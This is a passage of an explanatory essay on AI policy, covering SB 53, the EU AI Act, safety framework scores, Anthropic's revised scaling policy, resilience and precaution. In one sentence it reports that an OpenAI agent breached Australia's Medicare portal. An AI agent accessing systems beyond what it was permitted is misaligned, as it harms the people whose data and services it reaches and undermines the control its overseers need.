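| Precaution | A plausible route to severe or irreversible harm | Possibly very high, because people lose the benefits of whatever is restricted |

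### Reporting and testing duties

California's SB 53, which replaced the vetoed SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up ways to report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as building the evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development.

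The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used wording such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

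The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%, though that is three times the median. The study also scores companies on what they have written down, and they may do more or less in practice.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones can show that they comply by signing its code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, so they have less freedom than in California to decide what it contains. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fines can reach 3%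 of a company's worldwide revenue, or $300 million on revenue of $10 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Congress could still greatly weaken SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state rules on AI, while New York has copied SB 53 and other states are considering similar laws.

If the threat models behind these laws are wrong, the main loss is the time companies spend on reports. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that reporting duties would make sense even if today's safety tests were worthless, because regulators need the reports to design better requirements. But reports from worthless tests could convince people that a dangerous model was safe.

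Reporting duties can also miss the precursors that analysts most need to know about. SB 53 mostly defines a critical incident by death, injury or a catastrophic risk. An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal was such a precursor, but it injured nobody, so it probably would not have counted.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a particular precaution if a test shows that an AI system has a certain capability. The news site Transformer calls the test result a "tripwire" and considers the approach evidence-based, because no restriction applies until someone has found the capability. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Bommasani and colleagues want a similar "blueprint" that matches possible conditions to policy responses.

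Anthropic published the first major set of these commitments in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matched safeguards to levels of model capability, and implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that commitment.

The policy had worked in some respects. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched these filters on in May 2025. They were affordable, and Anthropic could introduce them without anyone else's cooperation.

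The tests were less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company introduced the safeguards anyway, but the unclear evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

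A similar problem arose with the automation of AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully replace a junior researcher, but said it was becoming harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept a higher one. The timing does not prove that the difficulty caused the change. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were expensive.

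Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the break-even formula, a pause by one company could have a very small r and a very large C. Some safeguards for later levels were also more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that judged the highest level of security against theft by states "currently not possible".

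The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals, along with a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

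Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They note that earlier versions already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would not keep. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless.

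The episode is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises to pause, since the company that scored highest for its safety framework withdrew its promise before any model had triggered a pause. It is weaker evidence against if-then rules in general. A national law binding every large developer would remove much of the competitive pressure, though not that from developers abroad, and legislators would still have to define thresholds so that tests could determine whether a model had crossed them.

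An if-then rule based on a mistaken threat model does little harm as long as no AI model crosses its threshold. The risk is that a model crosses it for a reason unrelated to actual danger. A rule that required a pause once a model outscored virologists on a written test would have applied in 2025, before the trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. They argue that nobody can identify AI's risks well enough before deployment to prevent them one by one. Their proposals include early warning systems, a stronger free press, more technical expertise in government, and help for software developers who want to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They call most of these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops.

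The break-even formula shows why measures that also protect against non-AI harms are attractive. Suppose the $1 billion measure is a network that detects new diseases in sewage, and that it halves the chance of a $200 billion epidemic, whatever the cause. If the chance of a natural epidemic of that size is 2%, preventing natural epidemics alone saves $2 billion on average. That is twice the network's cost, so even someone who thinks the threat model of an AI-assisted pandemic is nonsense should support it.

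Some resilience policies could turn out to be mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour releasing AI models openly, so that defenders can use them and no single company controls the technology. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Open release also makes mistakes harder to correct, because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, as Bengio and colleagues note. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

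Some analysts oppose *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. These are good reasons to expect restrictions to fail eventually, but a delay can still be useful if defenders use the time. Two years might be long enough to build a network that monitors sewage for pathogens.

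Resilience is least helpful when the harm destroys the means of recovery. A country can rebuild its hospitals' computer systems after an attack, but after a successful coup the new ruler controls the courts and police that would have reversed it. Some resilience measures, such as an independent press, might make a coup less likely to succeed, but they would have to work before the new ruler takes control.

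### Precaution and irreversible harm

The *precautionary principle* comes in several versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version requires whoever wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe. The Rio version is compatible with the break-even calculation, but the stronger one could block almost anything, since nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a disaster.

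In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) defends precaution for AI, pointing out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws.

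Tokson recommends *maximin*, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Taken literally, this rule gives odd results. The $1 billion measure only halves the chance of the loss, so the worst case is a $201 billion loss with the measure and a $200 billion loss without it. Someone following maximin would therefore reject the measure even if the disaster were 90% likely. They would also pay any price below $200 billion for a measure that ruled out the disaster, even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

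Tokson avoids the second result by applying the rule only when the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial. Someone then has to decide whether the risk is trivial, which brings back the dispute about probabilities. He relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equivalent. In the largest such survey of the time, by the research group AI Impacts, between 38% and 51% of experts gave at least that chance, depending on how the question was worded. That is still a large share, but the experts' estimates are not independent of the threat models they are supposed to support.

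Restrictions have worst cases too. A ban on advanced AI could delay a treatment that would have saved millions of lives, or leave the technology to a government that ignored the ban. If both banning and allowing advanced AI could end in catastrophe, a rule based only on worst cases does not clearly favour either.

Precaution is easier to defend when the harm is irreversible and the restriction can be lifted. If a company holds back a downloadable model for six months and the threat model turns out to be wrong, people have lost six months of benefits. But the company cannot get the model back if it has already released it when the threat model proves right. This is a reason to delay the release while useful tests are under way, but not indefinitely.

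Governments can also make their own decisions easier to reverse. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole when governments agreed, in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty required regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence grew. An AI law could include similar reviews, or expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it, so that a rule based on a mistaken threat model would not last just because nobody repealed it.
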